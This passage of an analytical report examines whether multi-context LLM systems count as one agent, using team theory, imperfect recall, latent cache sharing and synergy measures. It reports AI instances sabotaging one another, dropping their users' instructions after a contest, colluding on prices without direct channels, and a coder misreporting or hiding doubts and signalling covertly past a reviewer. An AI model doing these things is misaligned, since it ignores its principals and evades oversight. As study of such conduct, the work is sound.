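- They have the same description of the problem and a joint plan, and each can rely on the others having them too.
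- Each member can put its whole observation into a message.
- Messages cost nothing.
- Messages arrive unaltered before anyone acts.
- Every member remembers everything it has observed and received.

Truthfulness is not on the list because it follows from the rest. Suppose a team does well with some other way of communicating, such as silence, summaries or even lies. A member that has everyone's full observations can work out what each teammate would have sent under that scheme, and then act as it would have acted. Full and honest reporting therefore does at least as well as any alternative. (Tran and Kiela's argument for single contexts has the same form.)

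Once everyone reports everything, all members have the same history. Write oₜ for the full set of observations (o¹ₜ, …, oᵐₜ) at step t. The team's plan is then a single rule,

(o₁, …, oₜ) → (a¹ₜ, …, aᵐₜ)

Communication turns several agents into one in the sense that a single agent with every member's sensors and control of every member's actions could follow the same rule and get exactly the same reward.

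The merger also makes planning easier. Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best policies for two or more agents that exchange no messages is NEXP-complete, so no method can solve all such problems in polynomial time. Exact methods probably need doubly exponential time. For a single agent, the problem is PSPACE-complete and exact methods take exponential time. Pynadath and Tambe showed that a team's problem is also PSPACE-complete when communication is free, but that when messages may carry a penalty, the general problem is as hard as it is without communication.

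A tiling puzzle from the proof by Bernstein and colleagues helps explain the gap. Two agents each receive a position on a large grid, and neither knows the other's. Each names a type of tile for its position. They lose if the positions are the same and the tiles differ, or if the positions are neighbours and the tiles don't fit together. To be sure of never losing, the agents need a consistent tiling of the whole grid before they start. If they could tell each other their positions, they would only have to find two tiles that fit.

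Whether communication makes a difference depends on how information is spread among the members. It makes none if each member can already observe the complete state on its own, or if no member can observe anything.

These theorems are about the best plan a team could follow, but LLM contexts don't compute best plans. The debating contexts in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's study rarely shared all their evidence, so an assessor has to check both whether a channel was open and what was sent through it.

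### Two contexts and two random bits

A small game shows how much each message helps. Context A sees a random bit x and context B sees a random bit y, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both must output their exclusive-or, x ⊕ y, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The team succeeds only if both answers are right.

| Messages before answering | What each context has when it answers | Chance that both are right |
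|---|---|---|
| None | Its own bit | 50% |
| One bit, from A to B | A has its own bit, B has both | 50% |
| One bit each way | Both bits | 100% |
| One bit each way, over links that each flip the bit 10% of the time | Its own bit, and a copy of the other that is right 90% of the time | 81% |

Without messages, A can't be right more than 50% of the time, because whatever x is, y is equally likely to make the answer 0 or 1. If the two agree beforehand to always answer 0, they are both right whenever the bits match, which is 50% of the time.

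One message from A to B gives B the answer but doesn't help A, so the team still fails half the time. If only B had to answer, the same message would raise success from 50% to 100%. A one-way message can therefore merge two contexts for a decision that the receiver makes alone, but not for one that requires both to answer.

In the last row, each context trusts the bit it receives and is right with probability 0.9. The links fail independently, so both are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With extra bandwidth, each context can send its bit three times and the other can take the majority, which is wrong only if at least two of the three copies flip. That has probability 0.028, so success rises to 0.972² ≈ 94%, and more repetition brings it arbitrarily close to 100%.

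### Cost, delay, summaries and missing plans

Suppose success adds 1 to a team's score and each message subtracts c. Exchanging two bits, one per message, raises the chance of success by 0.5, so it is worthwhile only if 2c is less than 0.5. If c is 0.3, the best team stays silent and fails half the time, even though it could communicate. The amount of communication matters in real products too. Sending the reviewer the coder's full 40,000-token history in each of five rounds would take 200,000 tokens, compared with 10,000 for the extracts.

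How much a delay hurts depends on how fast the situation changes. Suppose messages arrive one round late in a game of five rounds. If both contexts get new bits every round, the late messages are useless and the team succeeds 50% of the time. If the bits stay the same throughout, the team guesses only in the first round and succeeds (0.5 + 4) / 5 = 90% of the time on average. Pynadath and Tambe note that their model could describe delay and noise, but they prove their results for instant and correct messages.

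A summary leaves out whatever its writer did not expect to matter. Suppose two contexts each hold two random bits and can send only one bit each, and the team learns only afterwards whether it must combine their first bits or their second bits. If both contexts send their first bit, the team always succeeds when the first bits are needed and succeeds half the time otherwise, for an average of 75%. No other one-bit summary does better. The reviewer's extract has the same weakness, because someone wrote the extraction rule before anyone knew which fault would matter.

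On the other hand, even a short message can contain everything relevant to a decision. Each context in the original game could hold 40,000 tokens of private state, and one bit in each direction would still be enough. An assessor therefore only needs to ask whether the contexts share everything that could change the decision.

Lacking a common plan can hurt a team more than lacking communication. If the two contexts can't communicate, haven't agreed on an answer, and each pick 0 or 1 at random, both will be right only 25% of the time. If they exchange bits but B takes a 1 to mean "my bit is 0", B is always wrong and the team never succeeds, even though every message was free, instant, complete and honest. Copies of one model probably have an advantage because they learned the same conventions in training, but different prompts can still lead them to read the same message differently.

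### Why bandwidth can't merge opposed goals

Without a shared payoff, no improvement to the channel is enough to make A and B one agent. In a version of the game where only B has to answer and A scores a point whenever B is wrong, A can send B a message of any length about x. A does best to report the wrong bit if B trusts the message, and the right bit if B learns to reverse what it receives.

Suppose A's messages, in whatever code, let B work out x with probability q, where q is above 50%. A then scores 1 − q on average. If A instead chose its messages without regard to x, for instance by tossing a coin, B would be right exactly half the time whatever it did with them, and A would score more. A therefore has no reason to keep sending messages that help B. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own rule, B learns nothing about x, whether the message is one bit or a gigabyte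 long.

Agents inside an LLM product would usually have goals that conflict only in part. Suppose training has left the coder aiming to get its fixes approved and the reviewer aiming to approve only sound ones, and the coder has noticed a fault in a fifth of the fixes. If the reviewer approves every fix that the coder declares sound, the coder does best to declare them all sound. The reviewer then learns nothing from the declaration and should still put the chance of such a fault at 20%.

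The script can reduce this problem by copying the coder's history directly, so that the coder doesn't choose what to report. This is an advantage of software over human teams. But a coder trained under this arrangement might learn not to write down its doubts. Even perfect copying would merge only the information, which wouldn't by itself make the contexts one agent, just as two chess players who see the same board are still two players.

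The usual mathematics of teams doesn't cover these cases. *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players* (2025) points out that the standard solutions for a team against an adversary assume that all its members have the same utility function. Anyone applying the free-communication result to an LLM system must first show that the contexts share a goal. A prompt telling them to "work together" is only weak evidence that they do.

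### A team as one forgetful player

Game theorists have also approached the question by starting with one player and taking away some of its memory. A player has perfect recall if it never forgets what it has observed or done. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes Isbell's earlier interpretation of a player without perfect recall as an organisation whose members have the same interests and act on different occasions. The player's strategy is the collection of instructions given to the members.

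Software developers are in much the same position as the head office of that organisation. They write the prompts for the coder and the reviewer before anyone has reported a bug, and those prompts have to work even though neither context can use information that only the other has seen.

One player can also play the exclusive-or game. She looks at both bits, then writes one answer while remembering only x and another while remembering only y. She succeeds 50% of the time, the same as the two contexts without messages. If she remembers both bits for both answers, she always succeeds.

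Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced a solution for teams that face an adversary, and later authors treat such teams as single players with imperfect recall. Zhang, Farina and Sandholm (2022), in *Team Belief DAG*, explain that the conversion works in both directions. A team becomes one player with imperfect recall if we ignore which member makes which decision, and such a player becomes a team if we divide its decisions among members so that each member remembers everything it has seen. Zhang and colleagues consider the choice between the two descriptions rather arbitrary for their purposes. If the members can communicate privately during play, like poker players who secretly show each other their cards, the team is equivalent to one player with perfect recall.

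Memory can also help when it carries no observation. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2024) describes a footballer who chooses left or right before the whistle, then chooses again just before she kicks a penalty, after forgetting her first choice. She can score only if the two choices agree. If she tosses a fair coin each time, they agree half the time, and the goalkeeper guesses the wrong side in half of those cases, so she scores 25% of the time. If she could remember one toss and use it for both choices, she would score 50% of the time.

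Two teammates can get the same benefit by agreeing on a random number before play. The lecture notes *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021) rank teams by when they can communicate. A team that never communicates does worst, one that coordinates beforehand does better, and one that communicates privately during play does best. A developer can let two contexts coordinate beforehand by putting the same random number in both prompts, so they may not have acted independently even if the log shows no messages between them.

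*A Marriage between Adversarial Team Games and 2-player Games* (2022) represents the team as a single player, a coordinator who has only the information common to all members and tells each one what to do for every private observation it might have. In the exclusive-or game without messages, the coordinator can give each of the two contexts one of four rules, and none of the 16 combinations succeeds more than half the time.

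By this equivalence, an assessor can call any team with a common payoff one agent, but can then no longer assume that what one part of the agent has learned is available to the other parts. The same system can be described as two agents that each remember what they saw or as one agent that forgets. The choice of description doesn't change what information is available at each decision or whether the payoffs agree.

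Comparing payoffs with and without the missing information is one way to judge how much it matters. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) defines the value of recall as the ratio between the payoff a player can get with imperfect recall and the payoff it can get in a version of the game where it forgets less. In the exclusive-or game, remembering both bits doubles the payoff. If the ratio for a real system were close to 1, calling it one agent or two would hardly affect predictions of its best performance. Nobody can calculate this ratio for an LLM product with much confidence, but experiments that merge contexts give a rough idea.

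A team also differs from a single planner in that it can get stuck on a worse plan. In an example from Piccione and Rubinstein, a player chooses L or R, forgets the choice, and then chooses l or r. The best plan is R followed by r. But if we treat the two choices as made by separate "selves" with the same payoff, L followed by l is also stable, because neither self can gain by changing its choice alone. A planner who controls both choices would switch them together. If a developer retrains only the coder and not the reviewer, the pair could remain stuck in the same way, even though both aim at the same result.

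### Copies that can't tell which copy they are

Copies of one model fit the description of the forgetful player unusually well. Tewolde and colleagues describe a single agent with several instances in one environment, where one instance lacks what another has just learned. They also describe an AI that developers test in a simulation and that later has to act in the real world without remembering the test.

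Copies can be absent-minded, which means they can't tell whether they have already been in their present situation. In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023), an agent is absent-minded when several of its decisions share one decision rule. Two contexts with the same weights and the same text share a rule in this way.

Suppose a developer starts two copies of the coder with identical contexts and asks each to fix one of two bugs. If the model picks its words by a deterministic rule, both copies choose the same bug and the other bug stays unfixed. If each copy instead chooses at random with equal odds, they cover both bugs half the time. If one prompt contains "you are copy 1" and the other "you are copy 2", the copies can cover both bugs every time without exchanging a message. Waites's line giving the number of compactions helped in the same way.

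Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example is an absent-minded driver. He has to leave a motorway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and if he misses both exits he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he can't remember whether he has passed one. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

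4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is about 1.33. So he plans to leave with probability 1/3.

But he may reconsider when he reaches an exit. Under his plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so the chance that he is now at the first is 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If he now chooses a new p for the rest of the trip, the best value is 1/3, so he wants to leave twice as often as he planned. The only plan he wouldn't revise is to leave with probability 5/9, and its expected payoff is lower, about 1.19.

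The conflict disappears if he treats the driver at the other exit as a separate "twin" who will follow the original plan whatever he does now. Leaving and continuing then both have an expected value of 1.6, so he has no reason to deviate. But if he assumes that his twin will copy his decision, he ends up with the inferior 5/9. Piccione and Rubinstein find both assumptions appealing in some cases and don't choose between them. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that planning and acting involve different considerations, but there is no paradox.

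Whether copies of a model count as one agent or several may affect how they behave. A developer who chooses one prompt for every copy can plan for all of them as a single player. A copy that reasons about its own situation has to decide whether to treat the others' choices as fixed or as following from its own, and the two assumptions can lead to different actions. This analysis assumes an ideal reasoner, and how a given LLM reasons about its copies has to be tested. If that reasoning causes problems, the developer can easily fix them by telling each copy its position.

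### Passing internal states instead of text

Contexts that exchange text do not pass on their activations, so researchers have developed latent communication, in which models exchange internal values directly. *Beyond tokens* (2026) compares 18 main methods by what they send, including representations of words, values from inside the network's layers, and the whole KV cache.

According to *KVMARK* (2026), LatentMAS passes the full cache from one agent to the next, and the receiver continues as if it had produced the cache itself. This requires models with the same architecture. *KVMARK* reports that LatentMAS was consistently more accurate than text-based pipelines in mathematics, commonsense reasoning and programming, without extra training.

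In Llama 3 70B, the cache holds 8 × 80 × 2 × 128 = 163,840 numbers for each token, counting both keys and values. At two bytes per number, the cache for the coder's 40,000 tokens would take up about 13 gigabytes, while the text itself would take up roughly 160 kilobytes.

Most of that difference is not extra information, because a reviewer on the same model could rebuild nearly the same cache by reading the coder's full context. A full cache gives the reviewer much more information than a 2,000-token extract, but compared with the full transcript it mainly saves time. The exception is a system like LatentMAS, where the sender does some of its reasoning in internal values that it never turns into words, so a transcript would leave that reasoning out.

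*Agent Primitives* (2026) comes closest to joining two contexts. It places agent A's cache next to agent B's system prompt, renumbers the positions, and has B continue writing from the result as one continuous sequence. This works because the model produces each new token from the stored values, without needing the original words. But A computed those values under its own prompt. A reviewer given the coder's cache would start from the code as the coder had processed it, which isn't quite the same as reading the code afresh with instructions to find faults.

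Different models can exchange caches too. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) presents CacheFuse, which transfers caches between certain models of different sizes without training. The receiver produced its first token up to 12.2 times faster than with text, and the two models together sometimes did better than either alone. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) instead trains an interface that translates one model's cache for another. When the receiver hadn't seen the sender's input, this method beat both text and an earlier cache method in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and Qwen3 model pairs.

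In a further test with three agents, the receiver combined the caches of two others that had each read different documents. In all three configurations, it answered more accurately than a receiver that had read all the documents itself. An ideal reader of all the documents would have done at least as well as the receiver that used the caches. The result suggests that real models use some forms of the same information better than others, although the trained interface may also explain part of the advantage.

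Latent communication can avoid much of the computation, delay and information loss of communicating in text. It changes the number of agents only if those were what kept the contexts separate. Handing over a whole cache is like compaction with far less loss, so one agent continues if the coder stops, and there are two if the coder keeps working. As the exclusive-or game shows, a one-way transfer gives the sender no new information. To merge two contexts that both keep acting, the software would have to pass every relevant update in both directions before either acts.

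A cache can also mislead its receiver, as a message can. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) studies groups in which each agent holds part of the evidence and some agents are malicious, and compares transfers of full caches with matching exchanges in text. *KVMARK* proposes a fragile watermark, a hidden mark that breaks when someone alters the cache. Such a mark can help show that a cache arrived as the sender made it, but a sender with opposed goals could also mark a misleading cache.

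### Training contexts to work together

Joint training affects the conditions that latent communication does not change. In Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain predict that AI companies will stop writing detailed roles for subagents and will instead train models to start and coordinate instances themselves. They compare today's elaborate prompts to "let's think step by step", a phrase that better training made unnecessary. They also say that coordination already matters in Claude Code, where instances can change the same repository and interfere with each other's work.

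Their evidence is mostly indirect. It includes job advertisements for multi-agent research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the gains from existing systems with prompted roles. They accept that such systems use more tokens (Anthropic's research product used 3.75 times as many as a single agent) and help less when subtasks need a lot of shared context. The article makes a reasonable case for a trend, but it doesn't report how a jointly trained system behaves.

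Suppose a developer uses such training in the exclusive-or game, rewarding both contexts only when both answers are right. Without messages, training can teach them to answer 0 every time and reach 50%, but more training can't improve on that, because neither has the other's bit. If each can send one bit, training can teach them a shared code and bring them to 100%. Any code works if both use it, even one where 1 stands for 0, which a person reading the log would misunderstand.

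Trained contexts may also communicate without a dedicated channel. Pynadath and Tambe mention that ordinary actions can signal to teammates, although they still classify such teams as having no communication. A coder could come to signal to the reviewer which parts it is unsure about by how it names its variables. An assessor who looks only at the official messages would then underestimate how much information the two share.

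Joint training can therefore turn contexts with separate aims and habits into a team, which we can describe as one forgetful player. It doesn't improve that player's memory. It also doesn't guarantee a common goal, because two contexts that earn the same reward in training can still learn to pursue different goals when circumstances change. Someone who wants to count them as one should test them in situations where the shared reward and each context's likely habits favor different actions.

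### Counting one decision at a time

The free-communication conditions can hold for one decision and fail for another, so it is often most useful to count agents one decision at a time. Suppose the coder and the reviewer, in their original form, both really aim for a working fix. When the coder revises its code, it has its own history and the reviewer's verdict, which is nearly all the information in the two contexts. A single agent would be in much the same position, so the assessor can treat the two as one for this decision.

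The reviewer decides whether to approve without seeing 38,000 tokens of the coder's history. If the coder noticed the empty-input crash in those tokens, the reviewer lacks the decisive fact even though it exists elsewhere in the system. The coder and the reviewer therefore count as two agents for the approval decision.

To do this for a larger system, the assessor can list the decisions that could cause serious harm and trace the information behind each one. The trace should show which context had the relevant facts, whether those facts reached the acting context before it acted, and whether the sender had any reason to distort them. If the facts arrived in time and the contexts had the same aim, the contexts count as one agent for that decision. If only some of the facts arrived, the contexts have partly merged, and statistical measures of integration may help estimate how far.

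## Measuring whether a group of contexts behaves as a unit

Tracing the information behind each decision requires full logs, but an outside investigator may have only the outputs of each context. Even complete logs don't show whether a context used what it received. When the design and the logs don't settle how many agents there are, an assessor can look for statistical signs of integration in the recorded behaviour, then change the system and run it again.

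### Mutual information and synergy

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Let X₁ and X₂ be the two fair bits in the exclusive-or game, and let Y be their exclusive-or. Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Knowing only X₁ or only X₂ doesn't change those odds.

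| What an observer knows | Remaining uncertainty about Y | Information about Y |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| X₂ only | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The two bits carry this information jointly and neither carries any of it alone, which is what synergy means. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide the total into four parts:

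I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy

If X₁ and X₂ were both copies of Y, the whole bit would be redundancy. If X₁ were a copy of Y and X₂ an unrelated coin toss, the bit would be unique to X₁.

Most cases are less clear, because the data give three equations for these four unknowns. For example, let Y be 1 only if both bits are 1. Each bit alone gives 0.311 bits of information about Y, and both together give 0.811. The synergy is 0.189 bits according to *Functional Information Decomposition* (2025) and 0.311 by a method that Riedl and Rosas work through. It is 0.5 under the common choice of setting the redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single-bit amounts. A reported amount of synergy therefore means little without the formula used to calculate it.

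Information measures can also help find the boundary of a unit. Biologists have this problem with ant colonies. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) proposes adding parts to a candidate unit for as long as this helps to predict the unit's own future. Adding a part is justified if it raises autonomy, which is the information that the unit's present state gives about its next state, and lowers non-closure, which is the additional information that the environment gives about that next state.

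Suppose contexts A and B each hold one random bit. In every round, A replaces its bit with the exclusive-or of both bits, and B replaces its bit with A's previous one. A alone has an autonomy of 0 and a non-closure of 1 bit, because nobody can predict its next bit without knowing B's. Together they have an autonomy of 2 bits and a non-closure of 0, so the boundary should include both. Now add an unrelated context C that keeps its own bit. Autonomy rises to 3 bits, because C predicts itself, but C stays outside the boundary because non-closure was already 0 and can't fall. The second condition, that non-closure must fall, is needed because autonomy never falls when a candidate grows.

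### Ten contexts and one hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) measures synergy in groups of LLM contexts that play a guessing game. Ten contexts running on the same model each guess a whole number from 0 to 50. Code adds up the guesses and tells every context whether the sum is above or below a hidden target. The contexts can't send messages, don't see each other's guesses and don't know how many others there are. Goldberg's criterion gives ten agents because each context has a private record of its guesses, while counting models gives one.

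Contexts that all guess alike usually fail. If the target is 254, ten guesses of 25 add up to 250 and ten guesses of 26 add up to 260, and the group can alternate between the two forever. It succeeds if, for example, four contexts guess 26 and six guess 25, but nobody assigns these roles.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 contexts in each of three conditions. In the control condition, the prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. In the second condition, each context also received a persona, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third condition kept the personas and added an instruction to consider, as a secondary approach, what the others might guess and how to complement them.

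For the analysis, Riedl expressed each guess as its distance from an equal share of the target and sorted these distances into two levels, high and low. He then calculated three main measures:

- Pair synergy is what two contexts' present guesses jointly reveal about their next guesses and neither reveals alone. Each group's score is the median over all pairs.
- The group-error score is I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁), where V is the gap between the sum and the target, t is the round and Xₖ is the guess of context k. It is positive if the group's error predicts its own next value better than the separate guesses do when we add up their contributions.
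- Triplet information is what three contexts' present guesses together reveal about the next group error.

The group-error score can miss synergy when the contexts behave alike. Suppose the present error gives 0.6 bits of information about the next one. If each of the ten guesses gives 0.05 bits, the score is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. If each gives the same 0.2 bits, the score is 0.6 − 2.0 = −1.4, because the formula subtracts the shared information ten times.

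Short records also inflate such measures. For two unrelated fair bits recorded over ten rounds, the estimate averages roughly 0.07 bits, although the true value is 0. Riedl therefore compared each group with shuffled versions of its own record. One kind of shuffle swaps guesses among the contexts within a round, which destroys stable roles but preserves the sum. Another reorders the record in short blocks of rounds, which breaks the links across time. As a further control, he simulated players that follow the midpoint rule mechanically and never coordinate.

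### Which groups looked most like a unit

The three measures gave different results. Each p-value below is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect, so a small p-value is strong evidence of an effect but does not necessarily mean the effect is large.

| Measure | Control | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of groups with significant pair synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
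| p-value for a positive group-error score | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| p-value for positive triplet information | 0.97 | 0.85 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The instruction to think about others weakened the evidence for synergy on the first two measures, but the contexts' guesses reliably predicted the group's next error only in groups that received it. In those groups, adding a third context to the best pair barely improved the prediction. Riedl concludes that these groups were stable because pairs of contexts aligned with the common feedback, and that personas gave the contexts lasting roles, which the extra instruction made complementary.

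The effects on the group-error score were small. After Riedl removed time trends, the median was 0.073 bits, compared with an entropy of about 1 bit for the two-level group error. About 3.5% of groups were individually significant on this score, fewer than the 5% we would expect by chance. The evidence supports a slight tendency across hundreds of groups, so the score would be little use to an assessor classifying one particular system.

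The ranking of the conditions also depends on the control. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and compared them with the mechanical players, only the third condition had significant pair synergy (p = 0.025). When he removed time trends instead, the third condition was the only one without significant pair synergy (p = 0.991). He considers the mechanical players the stricter control, which is reasonable because they play the same game. But because the result reverses with the choice of control, it is weak evidence for how many agents there are.

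The three conditions had similar success rates. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). This fits the game, in which the contexts must aim at the same target but guess different numbers. The evidence that the third condition raised success by increasing synergy was borderline (p = 0.053).

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 solved between 51% and 75% of their games. Groups of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B solved at most 14% and mostly swung between too high and too low, yet about a tenth of them had significant pair synergy. Qwen3 contexts sometimes reasoned in endless loops. They had learned that 8 was too low and 9 was too high, and didn't accept that the other players' changing guesses could explain this. Riedl had to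 add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Synergy without a shared goal

Synergy does not imply a shared goal. Suppose A and B each choose a bit, and A wins if the bits are equal while B wins if they differ. The best strategy for each is to choose at random, so neither bit alone gives any information about who wins, but together they determine it. The synergy is 1 bit, the maximum for this outcome, although the players want opposite things and never communicate.

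Contexts that have merged in the sense of team theory can also have no synergy. Before the two contexts in the exclusive-or game exchange their bits, the correct answer can be worked out only from both bits together. Afterwards each context can give the answer alone, so their outputs are fully redundant. If synergy were the mark of a single agent, communication would have made the pair less of a unit. Redundancy isn't a reliable mark either, because two copies that have never been in contact can give the same answer to the same question.

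The code between the contexts can create a statistical link too. In Riedl's game, every context reacts to feedback that depends on the sum of all the guesses, so their behaviour would be correlated even if none of them considered the others. His mechanical players help separate this effect from coordination. Riedl and Rosas add that a group-error score can be positive just because the group signal predicts itself while each part barely predicts it. They also warn that synergy in recorded data doesn't establish what causes what, and that complex behaviour doesn't prove that the mechanism is complex.

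Because Riedl randomised the prompts, his results support one causal claim, that the prompts changed how the groups coordinated. He points out that the measures don't indicate consciousness or sophisticated thought, since simple systems can also have synergy.

The analyst also has to choose the parts, the outcome and the time step, and different choices can give different results. The full decomposition becomes intractable with six or more parts, which is one reason Riedl worked with pairs and triplets. The coder and the reviewer are only two parts, but they exchange at most five rounds per bug, so an assessor would have to combine records from many bugs. The result would describe the product's usual behaviour rather than its behaviour on any single task.

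### Three copies with contradictory instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a more direct test of whether contexts on the same weights act as one. The researchers started three instances of one Claude model on separate virtual machines and told each to translate the same program, on a fourth machine, into a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

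Instances of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and disguised their own code as another instance's work. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled after four hours, while 98% of episodes with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

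This is strong evidence against using weights alone to count goals. Each episode used one set of weights, but anyone who expected a single agent would not have predicted that its parts would lock each other out. Three agents with three goals explain the behaviour much better. The weights still mattered, since changing the model changed whether the conflict ended by force or by agreement. An assessor would need the prompts to predict which agents oppose each other and the weights to predict how they handle the conflict.

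Anthropic wrote the conflict into the prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how often copies with compatible tasks come into conflict. The number of agents, when counted by goals, can also change during an episode. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the instances held a performance contest between the languages, and the losing instances accepted the result and stopped following their users' original instructions. From then on, one goal might explain the behavior of all three instances, although two of the three tasks would remain undone.

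### Groups compared with independent instances

In another experiment, Anthropic gave 45 instances the same prompt to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each instance had its own virtual machine, and the instances could coordinate on a shared forum and review each other's findings. A separate instance decided which findings were new and valid. With Mythos Preview, this group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens. Independent instances, each assigned to a particular part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens.

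That is about 9.9 vulnerabilities per million tokens for the group and 3.2 for the independent instances. But roughly half of the group's findings were outside the core directories where the independent instances had to search, and within those directories the two methods were about equally efficient. The two methods found only 12 vulnerabilities in common.

Members of the group built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of vulnerability, although they started with the same weights and prompt. Counting models doesn't reveal this division of labour. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of communication, because the group also had more tokens and more freedom over where to search. Running the same 45 instances with the forum switched off would be a better test.

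Some of Anthropic's other results are evidence that copies of a model can act alike without coordinating. When 30 instances of the same model started to build a game at the same time, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". Shared weights and similar prompts are enough to explain the matching names, so the match alone doesn't show that the instances had a common plan.

Even copies of the same model can have trouble sharing information. Anthropic gave groups of four instances a decision to make. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one member favoured the right one. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of the other models. A single instance with all the facts was right nearly every time. The Mythos 5 result suggests that the failure to share evidence in Sajjadi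 Mohammadabadi's experiment, which used a much weaker model, is not inherent to LLM groups.

### Changing the system and running it again

A record of two copies doing the same thing can't show whether they are connected. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) makes this point precisely for cellular automata, grids of cells that change by fixed rules. Two exact copies of a pattern have the same content, so their content doesn't distinguish two individuals from one. They are distinct because a change to one copy need not reach the other. The paper also proves that two systems can produce identical records and still contain different individuals.

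An assessor can apply this idea to LLM contexts by planting a harmless random fact. Suppose the assessor states the colour of the project's mascot in the coder's context, picking one of 16 colours at random for each run. If the assessor can always work out the colour from the reviewer's output, 4 bits have passed from one context to the other. If the guesses are right only one time in 16, none of this information has reached the output. The assessor needs many runs because LLM outputs vary at random. A connection may also carry some facts but not others.

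Three further checks test what a connection does. The assessor should run them on an isolated copy of the system and change one thing at a time.

| Check | Result that favours one agent | Result that favours several | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut a channel, or fill it with messages from unrelated tasks | The work gets much worse, because the contexts depended on each other | Each context works as before | A second channel carries the information, or the contexts are merely trading partners |
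| Give one context a different goal | The others adopt the new goal and help | The others keep the old goal and resist or work around the change | The others never notice the change |
| Replace one context with a fresh copy that has the same model, prompt and tools | Nothing changes, so the context had no private history that mattered | The work changes, because the old context knew something the copy doesn't | The task is too short for any history to matter |

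Anthropic's pricing experiments show how the first check can mislead. Three to eight instances acted as competing sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct channels, the sellers still matched each other's prices to the penny using the public list of offers. An assessor who cut only the private channel might have concluded that communication was irrelevant, even though the sellers could still respond to each other through the list.

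The first check is not enough on its own, because firms such as the sellers can depend on each other, or even collude, and still be separate firms. A large effect from cutting a channel is therefore evidence for one agent only if the goal check also supports that conclusion.

In the running example, suppose the assessor plants a fault in each of 400 fixes and the product removes 80% of them. The script then gives the coder verdicts from unrelated bugs, and the figure falls to 50%, so the coder depends on the reviewer. In a third version, the script clears the reviewer's history before every round, and the product removes 79%. With 400 fixes in each version, chance typically produces differences of about 3 points, so the reviewer's history seems to make little or no difference. By the test of private state, the product is one agent with a reviewing tool.

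Finally, the assessor tells the reviewer to approve fixes as quickly as possible, and the figure falls to 52%. The coder hasn't adopted the new goal, but it hasn't compensated for it either. Most of the benefit of review depends on an instruction that only the reviewer has, so an assessor interested in goals should treat the two contexts as separate. This is compatible with the result of clearing the history, which tested the reviewer's memory rather than its goal.

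## Using the count in a safety analysis

Clearing the reviewer's history hardly affected how many planted faults the product removed, but changing the reviewer's goal had a large effect. The coder and the reviewer therefore count as one agent by private state and as two by goals. An assessor who has to approve the product can use both results, because the decisions in a safety analysis depend on different features of the system. The assessor has to choose what to test and which failures to treat as independent, and if something goes wrong later, find the cause and choose where to repair it.

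### Choosing what to test

Most safety testers give a task to one model in one context. Even if the coder and the reviewer both pass such a test, the product may still be unsafe. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an "AI organization" as a group of LLM agents that have different roles, communicate, and work towards a common goal. It compares such organizations with a single agent on the same model in 12 tasks where worse conduct could bring better business results.

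In ten of the tasks, the organization was a consultancy answering a client's request. The researchers modelled the requests on actions that ten US federal agencies had taken against companies or people. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and minorities who keep refinancing their loans. Managers, specialists and interns emailed each other, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. LLM graders scored it for business value and for ethics, with criteria adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published principles for its models, so a low ethics score means the proposal departs from the developer's own standard.

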